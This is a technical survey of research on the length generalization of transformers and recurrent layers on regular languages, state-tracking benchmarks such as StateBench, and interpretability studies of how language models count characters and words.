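In August 2026, Yang and colleagues gave the first complete account of which regular languages have C-RASP programs. They motivate it with two languages whose automata look very similar. Strings in `(ab+bbaa)*` consist of the blocks ab and bbaa in any order, and strings in `(ab+aabb)*` do the same with ab and aabb. Transformers trained on strings of up to 50 symbols generalized to length 150 on the first language but not on the second.

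Each block in both languages has equally many a's and b's, so the number of a's minus the number of b's returns to 0 at the end of every block. In `(ab+bbaa)*`, tracking this difference alone is not enough, because it is −1 after both b and bba in a bbaa block. A second count separates the two cases by adding 1 whenever a b brings the difference to −1 and subtracting 1 whenever an a does.

| Part of the current block read so far | a's minus b's | Second count |
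|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | 0 |
| a | 1 | 0 |
| b | −1 | 1 |
| bb | −2 | 1 |
| bba | −1 | 0 |

Each of the five states now has its own pair of values. Any illegal symbol produces a pair that is not in the table. For example, reading an a after a lone b gives 0 and 1. A program can therefore count the positions with an illegal pair and accept the input if that count is 0 and both values end at 0.

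In `(ab+aabb)*`, the difference is 1 after both a and aab. These prefixes lead to different states, since appending abb to a gives aabb, which is in the language, while appending it to aab gives aababb, which is not. But no extra count can separate the two states. From either state, reading b completes the block. The amount this step adds to a count can depend only on the symbol and on what the program has already computed, which so far is the same for both states. The step therefore adds the same amount in both cases, so a count that has the same value at the end of every block must also have the same value in both states before the step.

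A program might instead use a count that can differ each time the automaton returns to the same state, such as the total number of a's. The proof by Yang and colleagues rules out these counts by repeating a loop many times before the part of the string that matters. Any count that changes over the loop eventually passes every threshold in the program, so comparisons that involve it then always give the same answer. Only balanced counts, which have the same value whenever the automaton returns to the same state, remain useful at every length.

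### A test for any automaton

This argument leads to a procedure that decides whether any regular language has a C-RASP program. The procedure starts from the language's smallest automaton and divides its states into groups. The automaton can go back and forth between states within a group but can never return to a group it has left. C-RASP can easily handle moves between groups because a program can check whether something has ever happened.

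Within a group, the procedure solves a system of linear equations to look for a number for each symbol such that the numbers along every loop add up to zero. Each solution is a balanced count that gives every state in the group a fixed value, so states with different values can be told apart. In the next round, the procedure assigns numbers to symbols combined with information from the earlier counts, as the second count did for `(ab+bbaa)*`. It stops when a round separates no further states. The language has a C-RASP program if and only if the procedure has separated all the states within each group from one another and from the states one step outside that group. The running time is polynomial in the size of the automaton.

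Some negative cases have short proofs. In parity, two 1s lead back to the starting state, so the number attached to 1 must be zero, and no count can distinguish Even from Odd. The same argument applies to any counter that wraps around, such as one that tracks the day of the week. For `(ab+bba)*`, the block `ab` requires the numbers for a and b to sum to zero, and `bba` requires the number for a plus twice the number for b to be zero, so both numbers must be zero.

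In the flip-flop, the symbols a and b each write one of two values to memory, and e does nothing. Writing b when the memory already holds b changes nothing, so b must have the number zero, and so must a. RDP-1, on which Li and Cotterell found mixed-up states inside trained transformers, fails for the same reason. Its symbols a and b₁ switch the automaton between two states, and repeating either has no further effect.

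Yang and colleagues also describe the positive cases, the regular languages in C-RASP, as exactly those that cascades of limited-depth bracket checkers can recognize. Each checker is a counter that moves up and down within a fixed range and enters a permanent error state if it leaves that range. These checkers replace the components in the Krohn–Rhodes theorem, memory units and simple groups, neither of which C-RASP can express.

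The resulting class lies strictly between the class of languages recognized by partially ordered automata, which never return to a state they have left, and the class of star-free languages. It also includes languages of brackets nested to a limited depth, but it excludes some star-free languages, such as the flip-flop.

The number of layers a transformer needs for a task at a fixed length doesn't determine whether it can carry the task over to longer inputs. One layer is enough for parity or the flip-flop up to a given length, but a model that has learned such a solution may fail on inputs twice as long.

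### The experiment with 125 languages

To test whether the boundary holds for trained transformers, Yang and colleagues assembled 125 regular languages, some from earlier studies and the rest generated at random. For each language, they used 10,000 strings of up to 50 symbols, training models with the GPT-2 architecture on four fifths and testing them on the rest. The models had to output the automaton's state after every symbol. Yang and colleagues then tested the models on longer strings, with 1,000 in each length range from 51–100 to 451–500 symbols.

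Two changes brought the models closer to the theory. First, they had no positional encodings, so information about the order of symbols came only from the rule that each position could attend only to earlier ones. Second, a separator followed every symbol, and the models answered at the separators, because otherwise a model could sometimes read the state off the latest symbol. For example, the last symbol of a string of a's and b's shows whether the string ends in b, but adding symbols that do nothing between the letters turns the task into a flip-flop.

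The results closely matched the theory. Models for languages in C-RASP stayed almost perfectly accurate far beyond the training lengths, while accuracy on the other languages usually collapsed soon after length 50. The same pattern appeared with ten times as much training data, and on 50 more complicated languages with training strings of up to 200 symbols.

Yang and colleagues chose the number of layers, the width and other settings separately for each language. Among the combinations that gave perfect accuracy at the training lengths, they kept the one that did best on the longest test strings. They then tried up to 1,000 random starting points until five runs were perfect at the training lengths. This selection favours success, so the failures on languages outside C-RASP are stronger evidence than the successes on languages inside it. The successes show that training can find a solution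 that generalizes, but perhaps not that a typical run will. The gap between languages inside and outside C-RASP remained when Yang and colleagues averaged over the five runs.

Li and Cotterell had concluded, more pessimistically, that transformers fail to length-generalize whenever the automaton is not partially ordered. Yang and colleagues point out that only three of the languages in that study were in C-RASP but not partially ordered. Li and Cotterell's models also learned to classify whole strings, while the models in this experiment had to answer at every position, which provides far more feedback per string. It is not yet clear which difference matters.

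Ordinary language models have positional encodings, and these change which finite-state tasks carry over to longer inputs. Huang and colleagues account for them with an extended C-RASP that can also use periodic and local information about position, but nobody has yet found a procedure that decides which regular languages the extended version can express. Yang and colleagues did not test large language models because the performance of those models depends on the prompt and the training data as well as on the architecture.

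### Unbounded counting and one-bit memory

C-RASP can express some tasks that no finite automaton can, though it can't express every finite-state task. Removing the depth limit of 2 from the program above makes it shorter and lets it accept brackets nested to any depth. The majority task, deciding whether a string has more a's than b's, takes a single comparison. A program for a^n b^n checks that the counts are equal and that no a comes after a b.

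| Task | States in the smallest automaton | C-RASP program? |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | no finite number | yes |
| Balanced brackets, any depth | no finite number | yes |
| a^n b^n | no finite number | yes |
| Balanced brackets, depth at most 2 | 4 | yes |
| `(ab+bbaa)*` | 6 | yes |
| `(ab+aabb)*` | 5 | no |
| Parity | 2 | no |
| Flip-flop with a symbol that does nothing | 2 | no |

In experiments from 2020, transformers generalized to longer strings on some languages that no finite automaton recognizes, and Huang and colleagues later found the same for majority. The number of states is therefore a poor predictor of whether a transformer will generalize to longer inputs. It can also mislead someone who extracts automata, since L* would keep adding states for a bracket checker that a five-line program describes completely.

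Transformers do not reliably carry the flip-flop task over to longer inputs, which is surprising because attention seems ideally suited to recalling the latest value. In 2023 Liu and colleagues tested this in *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling*. Their models read sequences of instructions to write a bit, ignore a bit or read back the stored bit, and had to give the right bit at each "read". The transformers mostly succeeded but made sporadic errors, which Liu and colleagues called attention glitches. Changes to training removed some of these errors but not all.

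Later work has explained this result. Huang and colleagues proved that the flip-flop has no C-RASP program, even in the version with information about positions, and the flip-flop was among the languages outside C-RASP in the August 2026 experiment with 125 languages. Adriaensen and Maene's transformers were perfect at length 100 on the grid with two squares, which is also a flip-flop. This does not contradict the earlier result, because the difficulty arises when the latest write may be arbitrarily far back, and in that language every symbol writes a value, so the state is always the latest symbol.

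Real tasks can contain a hidden flip-flop. Sarrof and colleagues studied plan verification, in which a model reads a starting situation, a list of actions and a goal, and decides whether every action is possible and the plan achieves the goal. In one example, actions put balls of a given colour into a bag or take all balls of that colour out. If a colour can be added only when it is absent and removed only when it is present, additions and removals alternate, as in a bracket language of depth 1, and the number of additions minus removals shows whether the colour is in the bag.

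If the rules also allow redundant actions, such as adding a colour that is already there, the difference no longer gives the answer. The model must find the last action that affected the colour, which is a flip-flop. Sarrof and colleagues proved that planning problems of the first type have programs in C-RASP with positions whenever the set of objects is fixed, and that some of the second type do not. A third type, in which the effect of an action depends on the current situation, can even contain parity. Their experiments on several planning problems agreed with these predictions. A transformer should therefore find it easier to follow a log in which every entry records a real change than one with redundant entries, even if both describe the same events.

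### How long the training strings must be

The guarantee of Huang and colleagues holds once training inputs reach some finite length. Izzo and colleagues derived the first estimates of that length, for transformers with one and two layers. Given two models and a long string, they simulate the long string by constructing a short one on which each model behaves almost the same as on the long one. If the two models agree on all short strings, they must therefore nearly agree on the long string too. For one-layer transformers with finite precision, the required length grows with the number of distinct symbols, the period of the position vectors, the size of the weights and the desired accuracy.

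Deeper programs have no such formula. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* proved in March 2026 that no algorithm can compute a sufficient training length from the maximum size of a C-RASP program, even if the program nests counting only two deep. The required length grows faster than any computable function of the program's size. An algorithm that computed a sufficient length could also be used to decide whether two programs accept the same strings, and therefore whether a program accepts at least one string. But a C-RASP program can encode equations in whole numbers, using each symbol's count as a variable, so that it accepts at least one string if and only if the equations have a solution. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can decide whether a solution exists for all such equations.

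The theorem covers the worst case over all programs of a given size. For any particular program, such as the one for brackets, some finite length is enough, and it may be short. But the theorem assumes a perfect learner that sees every string up to the chosen length, so its conclusion does not depend on weaknesses of gradient descent.

*Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* also shows that, for one fragment of C-RASP, a training length exponential in the size of the program is always enough for generalization to longer inputs, and sometimes necessary. Programs in this fragment can compare sums of counts with constants but cannot subtract one count from another, so they can check that a string has at least five a's but not that it has more a's than b's. The fragment has the same power as the fixed-precision transformers of Li and Cotterell, which recognize exactly the partially ordered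 languages.

*Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues, September 2026) reduces the number of training strings needed from doubly exponential to singly exponential. The larger number comes from counting every string up to an exponential length. But the strings needed to tell two programs apart can be very repetitive, so they can be written in a short form such as "a, repeated 1,000,000 times", whose length is polynomial in the size of the program. The proof covers the fragment without subtraction and programs that do not nest their counts.

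Zetzsche and colleagues use this result to explain a mismatch between theory and experiment. If a string may contain at most 100 a's, a C-RASP program can check whether their number is even by listing the cases 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 100. The theory therefore predicts length generalization, but transformers did not achieve it. The program grows in proportion to the limit, so the bound on the number of training strings grows exponentially with the limit. A program that checks whether a string contains more than 100 a's only needs to store the number 100 in a few binary digits, so the bound grows only polynomially. Transformers generalized almost perfectly on that task.

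This explanation fits the results but is not quite proven, because the bound for parity is only an upper limit and the task may need less data. It does suggest that the size of the shortest program matters as well as its existence, since a program that only lists cases is little better than the lookup trees that fit any function on short inputs.

The number of examples also trades off against their length. Henry and colleagues studied this in October 2026 for fixed-precision transformers without positional encodings. They imagine an automaton that reads a string and enters a permanent error state as soon as the trained model and the correct one give different outputs. This automaton is partially ordered, so the chains of states it can pass through have a maximum length. If C is an upper bound on that length and the two models agree on all strings of up to C symbols, they agree on every string.

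Random training strings barely longer than C are a very inefficient way to check this, because few of them reach the end of the chain. Suppose C is 10 and only one of the two symbols moves the automaton forward at each step. A random string of 10 symbols then has a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching the end, while a string of 20 symbols has a 59% chance. In the bound of Henry and colleagues, the number of examples needed is inversely proportional to this probability, so doubling the length reduces the number of examples by a factor of about 600. Once most strings reach the end, making them longer helps little.

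Their experiments with ordinary gradient descent showed the same pattern. One task was to detect whether all 15 letters of an alphabet had appeared, so a positive example needed at least 15 symbols. On test strings five times as long as the training strings, models often did better when trained on fewer, longer strings than on many short ones with the same total number of symbols. More complex tasks needed longer training strings and more of them, while model size made relatively little difference.

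The theory behind these experiments assumes a learner that draws random weights until one set fits the training data. It also covers a narrower range of tasks than C-RASP does, and excludes the majority task. The bounds contain constants that depend on how many values a number in the network can take. At ordinary precision, these constants are far too large for the bounds to be useful in choosing how long a particular model's training strings should be.

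## Carrying the state forward: written steps and recurrent layers

A transformer that answers in a single pass has too few layers to apply a transition table once per symbol, and the methods it learns instead often fail on longer inputs. A model can take one step per symbol by writing each state as text and reading it back before the next step, or by using recurrent layers, which hold a state in memory and update it at every symbol.

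The table shows both loops for parity on the string 1011. The recurrent layer holds a single number h, which starts at 0. A 1 in the input changes h to −h + 1, and a 0 leaves h unchanged.

| Symbol | Last state written | State the model writes next | New value of h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none (start in Even) | Odd | −0 + 1 = 1 |
| 0 | Odd | Odd | 1 |
| 1 | Odd | Even | −1 + 1 = 0 |
| 1 | Even | Odd | −0 + 1 = 1 |

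Changing the state after the third symbol would flip the final answer in both loops, but not in a model that recounts the 1s from the start at each position.

### Writing the state down

Chain of thought is text that a model writes before its answer, usually intermediate steps. Liu and colleagues tried it because their parity models failed on unusual counts of 1s. They trained a transformer on sequences that alternate between input symbols and states, and at test time the model filled in the states itself. After training on inputs of 40 symbols, it made no errors on inputs of up to 128, both on parity and on two kinds of bracket nested up to four deep. It also made none on parity when they changed the proportion of 1s.

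This worked only with a recency bias, which makes attention favour nearby tokens. Without it, the written states did not help with longer inputs. The model can still compute each answer from the input symbols, as before, without using the states it wrote, so correct written states are not enough to show that the model uses them.

Yifan Zhang and colleagues looked for evidence of such use in *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*. Each task was to combine elements of one of three groups, all of size 60. Z₆₀ is addition modulo 60, A₄ × Z₅ pairs an even permutation of four objects with a number modulo 5, and A₅ consists of the even permutations of five objects. Only A₅ is not solvable. The prompt gave the whole input, then a separator and the states so far.

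A GPT-2-style transformer with written states learned all three tasks almost perfectly. Transformers without them failed on longer sequences, even for A₄ × Z₅, where a constant-depth solution exists. In another test, each training sequence used elements from only one part of the group, such as the numbers below 30 in Z₆₀, while the test sequences mixed the parts. The transformer with written states still got everything right, so it is unlikely to have learned a pattern in the input sequences alone.

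At each step, attention heads copy the next input element to the position of the last written state, and MLPs in the final layers then combine the two. Of the 3,600 possible pairs of element and state, exactly 60 lead to each next state. For each neuron, the researchers took the 60 pairs on which it contributed most to the output and compared them with the 60 pairs that lead to each state. They assigned the neuron to a state if at least 12 pairs matched, which is a lenient threshold, though a random choice would match only one on average. By this criterion, 90.0% of the neurons in the last MLP matched a state, as did 79.6% in the one before and 38.7% in the one before that. About 15.5% of the neurons in the last MLP matched a state on all 60 pairs.

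They also measured how much the sets of active neurons overlap. If N and N′ are the neurons active on two prompts that lead to the same state, then

compression = |N ∩ N′| / |N ∪ N′|.

Distinction is 1 minus the same ratio, for two prompts that lead to different states. If two prompts each activate 100 neurons and share 95 of them, the ratio is 95/105, or about 0.90. Both measures averaged close to 1 at every step, as expected if the model merges prefixes that lead to the same state and separates all others. But these neurons are just before the output, where any accurate model has to separate the states.

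Altering the written states gives better evidence of a step-by-step computation. Errors in earlier states made almost no difference, while an error in the latest one reduced accuracy to 0.017. An automaton that reads the latest state would fail in the same way, because in a group the same element always takes two different states to two different results. But the low accuracy doesn't quite prove that the model applied the transition table to the false state, since random guessing among 60 states would also score 0.017.

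Training on text with such errors raised accuracy to 0.896 and made the model rely less on the written state. The model now recovered the true state from its activations one step earlier, where it had computed that state before the false one appeared in the text. When the researchers blocked attention to that position in the last layer, a probe's score for the correct next state fell from above 0.9 to nearly zero.

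Other models were trained on text that left out some of the states. Probes at the last position found the next three states, with later states appearing in deeper layers. Suppressing the first of these states also removed the second, so the models seem to apply a few transitions one after another within a single pass. Li, Guo and Andreas found no sequential method of this kind in models that had to track 100 permutations without writing anything down.

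Even with written steps, the transformer did not generalize to much longer inputs. After training on sequences of up to 20 elements, it got 99% of sequences right at length 20, 87% at length 22, 24% at length 24 and none at length 30. An LSTM, a standard recurrent network, made no errors at any of these lengths.

### Finding the next symbol and the latest value

The difficulty may come from finding the right input symbol for each step. It probably doesn't come from the transition table, which is the same at step 30 as at step 3. When the whole input comes first, as in an ordinary prompt, the model has to track its position in a long list. It doesn't have to do this when inputs and states alternate, because the symbol it needs is right beside the last state.

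Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, identify two tasks that are hard to carry over to longer inputs, whether the model is reading a prompt or its own earlier steps. One is this kind of copying, and the other is the flip-flop task, which is finding the latest value of something that has changed several times.

They prove that if a chain of thought for a yes-or-no task has a program in C-RASP with information about positions, the task belongs to TC⁰, the class that already limits what transformers can do in a single pass. Earlier proofs that written steps let transformers go far beyond TC⁰ establish only that suitable weights exist. With a fixed vocabulary, the extra power apparently comes without a guarantee of length generalization. If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, tracking five objects is one of the tasks without that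 guarantee. The theorem assumes that the whole input comes before the first written step, so it does not cover the alternating format.

Their remedy for copying gives each position a unique label, which they call a signpost. In a list of swaps, for example, each swap gets its own number, and the model writes that number beside the corresponding step. It can then find its place by matching labels. The number of labels must grow with the input, although a model with a fixed context window needs at most half as many labels as the window has tokens.

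To track the latest value, they record both the old and new values at each change. Suppose box A starts with a dog, and the text then records dog → apple, apple → dog and dog → cat. Counting the initial dog as an arrival, the dog has arrived twice and left twice, and the apple has arrived once and left once. The cat has arrived once and never left, so it must be in the box. The model can work this out by comparing counts, an operation that transformers generalize well, without looking for the most recent entry.

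Kraus and colleagues prove that transformers with both remedies can learn to simulate any Turing machine (the standard model of a computer with unlimited memory) and generalize to longer inputs. The proof assumes an idealized learner like the one in the C-RASP theorem.

In the new format for parity, the model writes a state only when it changes. On 1011 the usual trace is "odd, odd, even, odd". The new one starts with "even" and alternates, giving "even, odd, even, odd", and stops when it has one more entry than the input has 1s. To continue the trace, the model needs only its latest entry and a comparison of the number of entries with the number of 1s. It doesn't have to find the input symbol that matches each entry, so it can list the automaton's states in order without applying the transition table to the input one symbol at a time.

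In experiments with small transformers trained on lengths up to 30, this format remained accurate on parity up to length 60, while the usual trace failed. On swaps of five objects, models with signposts generalized to about 1.7 times the training length, and adding records of changes improved generalization further. These results come from the best three runs for each format. When trained on lengths up to 50, models for five objects mostly failed to generalize, and Kraus and colleagues suspect they needed more training.

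The same idea helped three pretrained models with up to 70 billion parameters. The models had to give the final values of variables in a piece of code without writing intermediate steps, and they did much better when a comment beside each assignment listed the old and new values.

### Why parity needs a negative number

LSTMs can follow any finite automaton, but they are slow to train because each update has to wait for the previous one. Many newer architectures therefore use linear recurrent layers, with updates of the form

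h_t = A(x_t) h_{t−1} + b(x_t),

where the matrix A and the vector b depend on the current symbol. Two such updates in a row combine into a single update of the same form, so a computer can combine them in pairs, as in an associative scan, and process a long text in parallel.

Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues*, state exactly when such a layer implements an automaton. There must be a function g that assigns an automaton state to every value of h, such that

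g(A(σ)h + b(σ)) = δ(g(h), σ)

for every symbol σ. In other words, updating h and then reading off the state must give the same result as reading off the state and then using the transition table. In the parity example, g assigns Even to 0 and Odd to 1. This is a stricter test than a probe, which checks the states but not the transitions between them.

The example works because a 1 multiplies h by −1 before adding 1. Mamba, a widely used linear architecture, originally allowed only multipliers between 0 and 1. If the multiplier for a 1 is 0.5 instead, then on a string of 1s h takes the values 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on, approaching 2. Eventually rounding makes successive values equal, and h no longer indicates whether the number of 1s is odd or even. With a multiplier of 1, h counts the 1s, which leaves the problem of determining whether an ever larger number is odd.

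For matrices, the corresponding multipliers are the eigenvalues, the factors by which a matrix scales or flips the directions it does not turn. Grazzi and colleagues proved that a linear recurrent network with finite precision cannot compute parity at every input length if all its eigenvalues are real and non-negative. Most architectures at the time had this restriction, including Mamba and DeltaNet. Extending the eigenvalue range from [0, 1] to [−1, 1] takes a small change to the formula and no extra computation.

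They trained models on sequences of up to 40 symbols and tested them on sequences of up to 256. A score of 0 means guessing and 1 means perfect. On parity, the change raised the best score of three runs from 0.000 to 1.000 for Mamba and from 0.017 to 1.000 for DeltaNet, while a transformer scored 0.022. Arithmetic modulo a fixed number was harder, with DeltaNet improving from 0.314 to 0.971 but Mamba only from 0.095 to 0.241. Counting modulo 3 requires a rotation, which Mamba cannot perform because it multiplies each coordinate separately.

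### Gated DeltaNet

*Gated Delta Networks* (2024) introduced Gated DeltaNet, which combines DeltaNet's way of replacing stored values with a gate that can clear the memory. Its state is a matrix S that stores values under keys:

S_t = α_t (I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) S_{t−1} + β_t k_t v_tᵀ.

The layer computes a key k (a unit vector), a value v, a write strength β and a gate α from each token. If α and β are both 1, the update erases whatever the memory S held under the key k and stores v there. If β is 0, the layer writes nothing. If α is below 1, the update shrinks everything already stored in S.

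When the key is always the same and v is a single number, the update reduces to

h_t = α(1 − β)h_{t−1} + βv.

With α = β = 1, h becomes v, so one layer can implement the flip-flop that is so difficult for transformers. With α = 1, β = 2 and v = ½, h becomes −h + 1, which is the parity update in the table. The eigenvalues of the matrix in brackets are 1 and 1 − β, so one of them is negative only if β is greater than 1. The usual version limits β to between 0 and 1.

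At β = 2, the matrix is a reflection, which can swap two objects. Grazzi and colleagues trained DeltaNet to track five objects when each symbol was a single swap or no change. A one-layer model with negative eigenvalues learned the task fully, while a five-layer model without them stayed accurate only slightly past the training length. An arbitrary permutation of five objects can take up to four swaps, but a DeltaNet layer performs only one reflection per token. When any permutation could occur, every model's accuracy on whole sequences fell to zero before length 30. Writing each permutation as four tokens gave the layers more steps, and a five-layer model then stayed accurate for about 50 permutations.

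### Four kinds of assignment

These tests used either very simple automata or one of the hardest. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) introduces StateBench, a benchmark that covers the range between them. Its four levels are based on the Krohn–Rhodes decomposition, and each corresponds to a kind of assignment in a computer program.

| Level | Code example | Components the automaton needs |
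|---|---|---|
| Constants ("r-trivial") | `let x = 4` | memory that changes at most once |
| Overwriting ("aperiodic") | `var x = 4`, later `x = 2` | flip-flops |
| Self-reference ("soluble") | `x = x + 5` | flip-flops and counters |
| Copying between variables ("general finite") | `x = y` | any simple groups, as in swapping variables |

The first level corresponds to partially ordered automata. Parity belongs to the third level, and tracking five objects belongs to the fourth.

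To make the levels comparable, the StateBench team started with sequences that mix swaps and assignments of new values. They replaced the swaps with additions for the third level and with plain values for the second. For the first level, they replaced every assignment with one that repeats the variable's initial value. All four versions have the same number of variables and assignments.

They trained models with 275 million parameters on sequences of 8 to 256 assignments and tested them on up to 64,000. On the first three levels, Gated DeltaNet stayed perfect up to 64,000 assignments. On the fourth, it was perfect at the training lengths. It generalized to only about ten times those lengths with negative eigenvalues, and not at all without them. Hybrids of transformer and Gated DeltaNet layers behaved much like Gated DeltaNet alone.

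The theorem of Grazzi and colleagues assumes exact multiplication, so the success on the third level without negative eigenvalues does not contradict it. The StateBench team found a counterexample that relies on rounding. Take β = 1, the key (−3/5, 4/5), and numbers stored as multiples of 1/25. The update then sends (9, 8)/25 to (10, 7)/25 and back again, which is enough to track parity. With exact arithmetic, applying the same matrix a second time would change nothing. This proves that such a solution exists, though the trained models may not use it.

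### Transformers on the easiest level

The transformers performed well at the training lengths on the first two levels but did not generalize fully to longer inputs, even on the first level. Those without positional encodings got worse as soon as the sequences exceeded 256 assignments. Those with rotary encodings, a common way to represent relative position, did not get worse until about ten times that length.

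In theory, the first level should be easy. Li and Cotterell proved that fixed-precision transformers can express exactly this class. It also lies within C-RASP, for which an idealized learner is guaranteed to generalize once the training sequences are long enough. In this benchmark, every assignment to x repeats the initial value of x, so a model could answer by copying any one of them and doesn't need a long memory.

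The failure also doesn't match the results of Yang and colleagues, who tested transformers on 125 languages and found that they usually generalized well on tasks in C-RASP. But Yang and colleagues selected settings and runs that did well, and they gave the models the correct state after every symbol. The StateBench models learned from a sequence followed by its final state, so they had much less guidance on what to compute along the way. Sequences of 256 assignments may also be too short for the guarantee to apply.

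Results from pretrained models suggest that architecture is not what limits performance on this level. StateBench tested Olmo 3 7B, an open transformer, and a hybrid version with Gated DeltaNet layers that allow negative eigenvalues. Both did well on constants. On overwriting, they reached only about 90%, and accuracy was lower on longer inputs. On the fourth level, both were at chance at every length (one in five, because they chose among five possible final states), so the hybrid's theoretical advantage made no visible difference.

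These scores are each model's best across six formats of the same problems, such as code, spreadsheet cells and people moving between rooms. Some small models were almost perfect on constants when the assignments were "magic numbers" hidden in ordinary prose, but close to chance when the same problems were about spreadsheet cells. A low score in one format doesn't necessarily mean that a model cannot track the state.

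### Frontier models and long chains of updates

The StateBench team also tested Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which had to produce the final state themselves. All four did well on constants and overwriting, but their accuracy on self-reference and copying between variables fell to chance as the inputs grew to between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens.

The harder levels matter for real programs. The team took Python functions from CRUXEval, a test of code understanding, and measured the share of steps at which changing a variable's value could affect the final result. The share was very low in many functions, as in the two easier levels, but very high in many others, as in the two harder ones.

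What the frontier models' failure shows depends on how much they could write before answering and whether they could run code. The team calls them reasoning models but doesn't report either condition. A model that could run code would need only a short program to solve any of these problems. Without code, it would have to write out a very long chain of states. The longest StateBench problems use about 15 tokens per assignment, so inputs of 10,000 to 64,000 tokens contain very roughly 700 to 4,000 assignments. A model that couldn't write out that many states would have to skip steps or compute many of them in a single pass.

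Even a model that wrote out every step would need to be extremely reliable. If each step is correct 99.9% of the time and a single error spoils the answer, the model is right about half the time after 700 steps and about 2% of the time after 4,000. A model that follows the right automaton with occasional errors could therefore show the same fall in accuracy as one that never steps through it. Checking the states the model writes, and finding where the first error occurs, would help tell the two apart.

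## Counting

A running count is one of the simplest states a model can track, because each relevant item adds one to it. A finite automaton needs more states the higher it has to count.

Counting modulo n takes n states, as in the parity machine, where n = 2. Counting up to a fixed bound N takes N + 1 states, one for each number from 0 to N. The machine also needs a rule for any further items, such as staying in the last state, which then means "N or more". Unbounded counting takes infinitely many states, as the proof about a^n b^n shows. Transformers can nevertheless compare unbounded counts in tasks such as majority and balanced brackets.

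Some bounded counter can always reproduce a model's correct answers on inputs of limited length. It is harder to tell whether the model represents each number as a separate state, but its mistakes offer some evidence. A bounded counter distinguishes 99 from 100 as reliably as 3 from 4. The model might instead store a graded magnitude, a quantity that grows with the count but that later layers can read only approximately. It might also keep separate digits, as an odometer does.

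| Mechanism | What it stores | Errors to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Counter modulo n | One of n states | The remainder is right at any length, but the total is unknown |
| Bounded counter | One of N + 1 states | None up to N, then the same answer every time |
| Digit counters with carries | Ten states per digit | Off by exactly 10 or 100, with the last digit right |
| Graded magnitude | A continuous value | Near misses that become larger and more common as the count grows |

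Suppose a model represents a count as a graded magnitude with normally distributed noise and answers with the nearest whole number. If the standard deviation of the noise is 2% of the count, the model is right about 80% of the time at a count of 20 and about 20% of the time at a count of 99. For any other fixed percentage, accuracy still falls from 80% to 20% as the count grows roughly fivefold.

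### Counting characters to the end of a line

Many documents break their lines at a fixed width, and a language model that predicts such text has to predict the line breaks too. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2026) explains how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, does this. In the paper's main example, lines hold up to 50 characters, and the current line has 42 and ends in "also called". The word "tin" would fit on that line, but "aluminum" would not, so the model has to start a new line if "aluminum" comes next.

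The model receives tokens, which don't come with character counts. To predict a line break, it has to count the characters since the last one, infer the line width from earlier lines, and compare the space left with the length of the next word. On prose that the researchers wrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters, it usually predicted the breaks correctly by the third line.

The count begins with attention heads in the first layer. Each head attends only to the last line break for the first few tokens of a line, then spreads its attention over recent tokens. The share of attention still on the line break therefore indicates roughly how many tokens the line has. The head in effect multiplies this number by four, the average number of characters in a token, and adjusts the result if the recent tokens are longer or shorter than average. Five heads in the first layer together predict the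 count with an R² of 0.93, and 11 heads in the first two layers reach 0.97.

The resulting counts lie on a winding curve (a one-dimensional manifold) in the residual stream. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150 and found that six dimensions captured 95% of the variation between these averages. The curve is a compromise that keeps neighbouring counts apart in few dimensions. On a straight line, either neighbouring counts would be too close together or the largest counts would need enormous activations, while giving each count its own dimension would take 150 dimensions.

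Using a method related to the sparse autoencoder, the researchers found ten features that mark overlapping stretches of this curve. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65, and the stretches get wider as the count grows. Probes trained to identify the exact count were typically off by about five characters.

Each line break stores the width of the line it ends, on a similar curve. Some attention heads, which Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads, compare this width with the current character count. An attention head scores a pair of positions by applying learned linear maps to their vectors and multiplying the results. In a boundary head, these maps rotate the curves so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. The head therefore attends strongly to the line break when the current line is almost full, whatever the line width. A single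 boundary head can't measure the remaining space. For example, one head responds similarly to 5 and 17 remaining characters. Several heads with different offsets resolve the ambiguity.

Near the end of the network, the model represents the space left on the line and the length of the next word along nearly perpendicular directions. Adding the two vectors gives every combination its own location, and a flat boundary separates the words that fit from those that don't.

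Gurnee and colleagues confirmed the main steps by changing the activations. Erasing the six dimensions that hold the count did much damage only where the next token was a line break. In the "aluminum" example, replacing the count's activations with the averages for other counts changed whether the model broke the line, even when they edited only the six dimensions. Changing the estimate of the remaining space had a similar effect.

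The researchers also used their understanding of the mechanism to design inputs that disrupt it. Some of the counting heads attend to the symbols @@, which mark the start of a section in files that list changes to code. Inserting @@ into the example, without changing the length of the line, drew these heads' attention away from the line break and disrupted the prediction. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tried had only a moderate effect, and strings that drew more attention away from the line break tended to disrupt the prediction more.

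### A countdown shared across tasks

In July 2026, a second study, *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, found a similar mechanism in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) asked the model for sentences of a given length, such as a 10-word sentence ending in "telescope". The length was almost always right for targets up to 10 words. The median error then grew slowly, to just under 4 words for a target of 24.

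To find where the model keeps the target length, the researchers used activation patching on pairs of prompts that differed only in that length. In one example, one prompt asked for seven words and the other for ten. They cut off the ten-word sentence after six words and, at the token "-word" that follows the number, copied in activations from the seven-word prompt. This made the final word, "telescope", much more likely to come next. Patching worked from about layer 4 to layer 18 and hardly at all after that, so later positions must read the target length at about layer 18.

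Three attention heads in that layer do the reading. One responds most strongly fairly early in the sentence, one in the middle, and one right at the end. Their combined output rises smoothly as the end approaches.

The model can also infer the target length. Given two random strings of 30 to 50 characters, it makes a third about as long. Dunefsky and colleagues replaced the activations at the closing marks of the first two strings with activations from strings of 10 to 24 characters. The model then predicted that the third string would end near the shorter length. The target length and the current position lie on curves that the heads align, as in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

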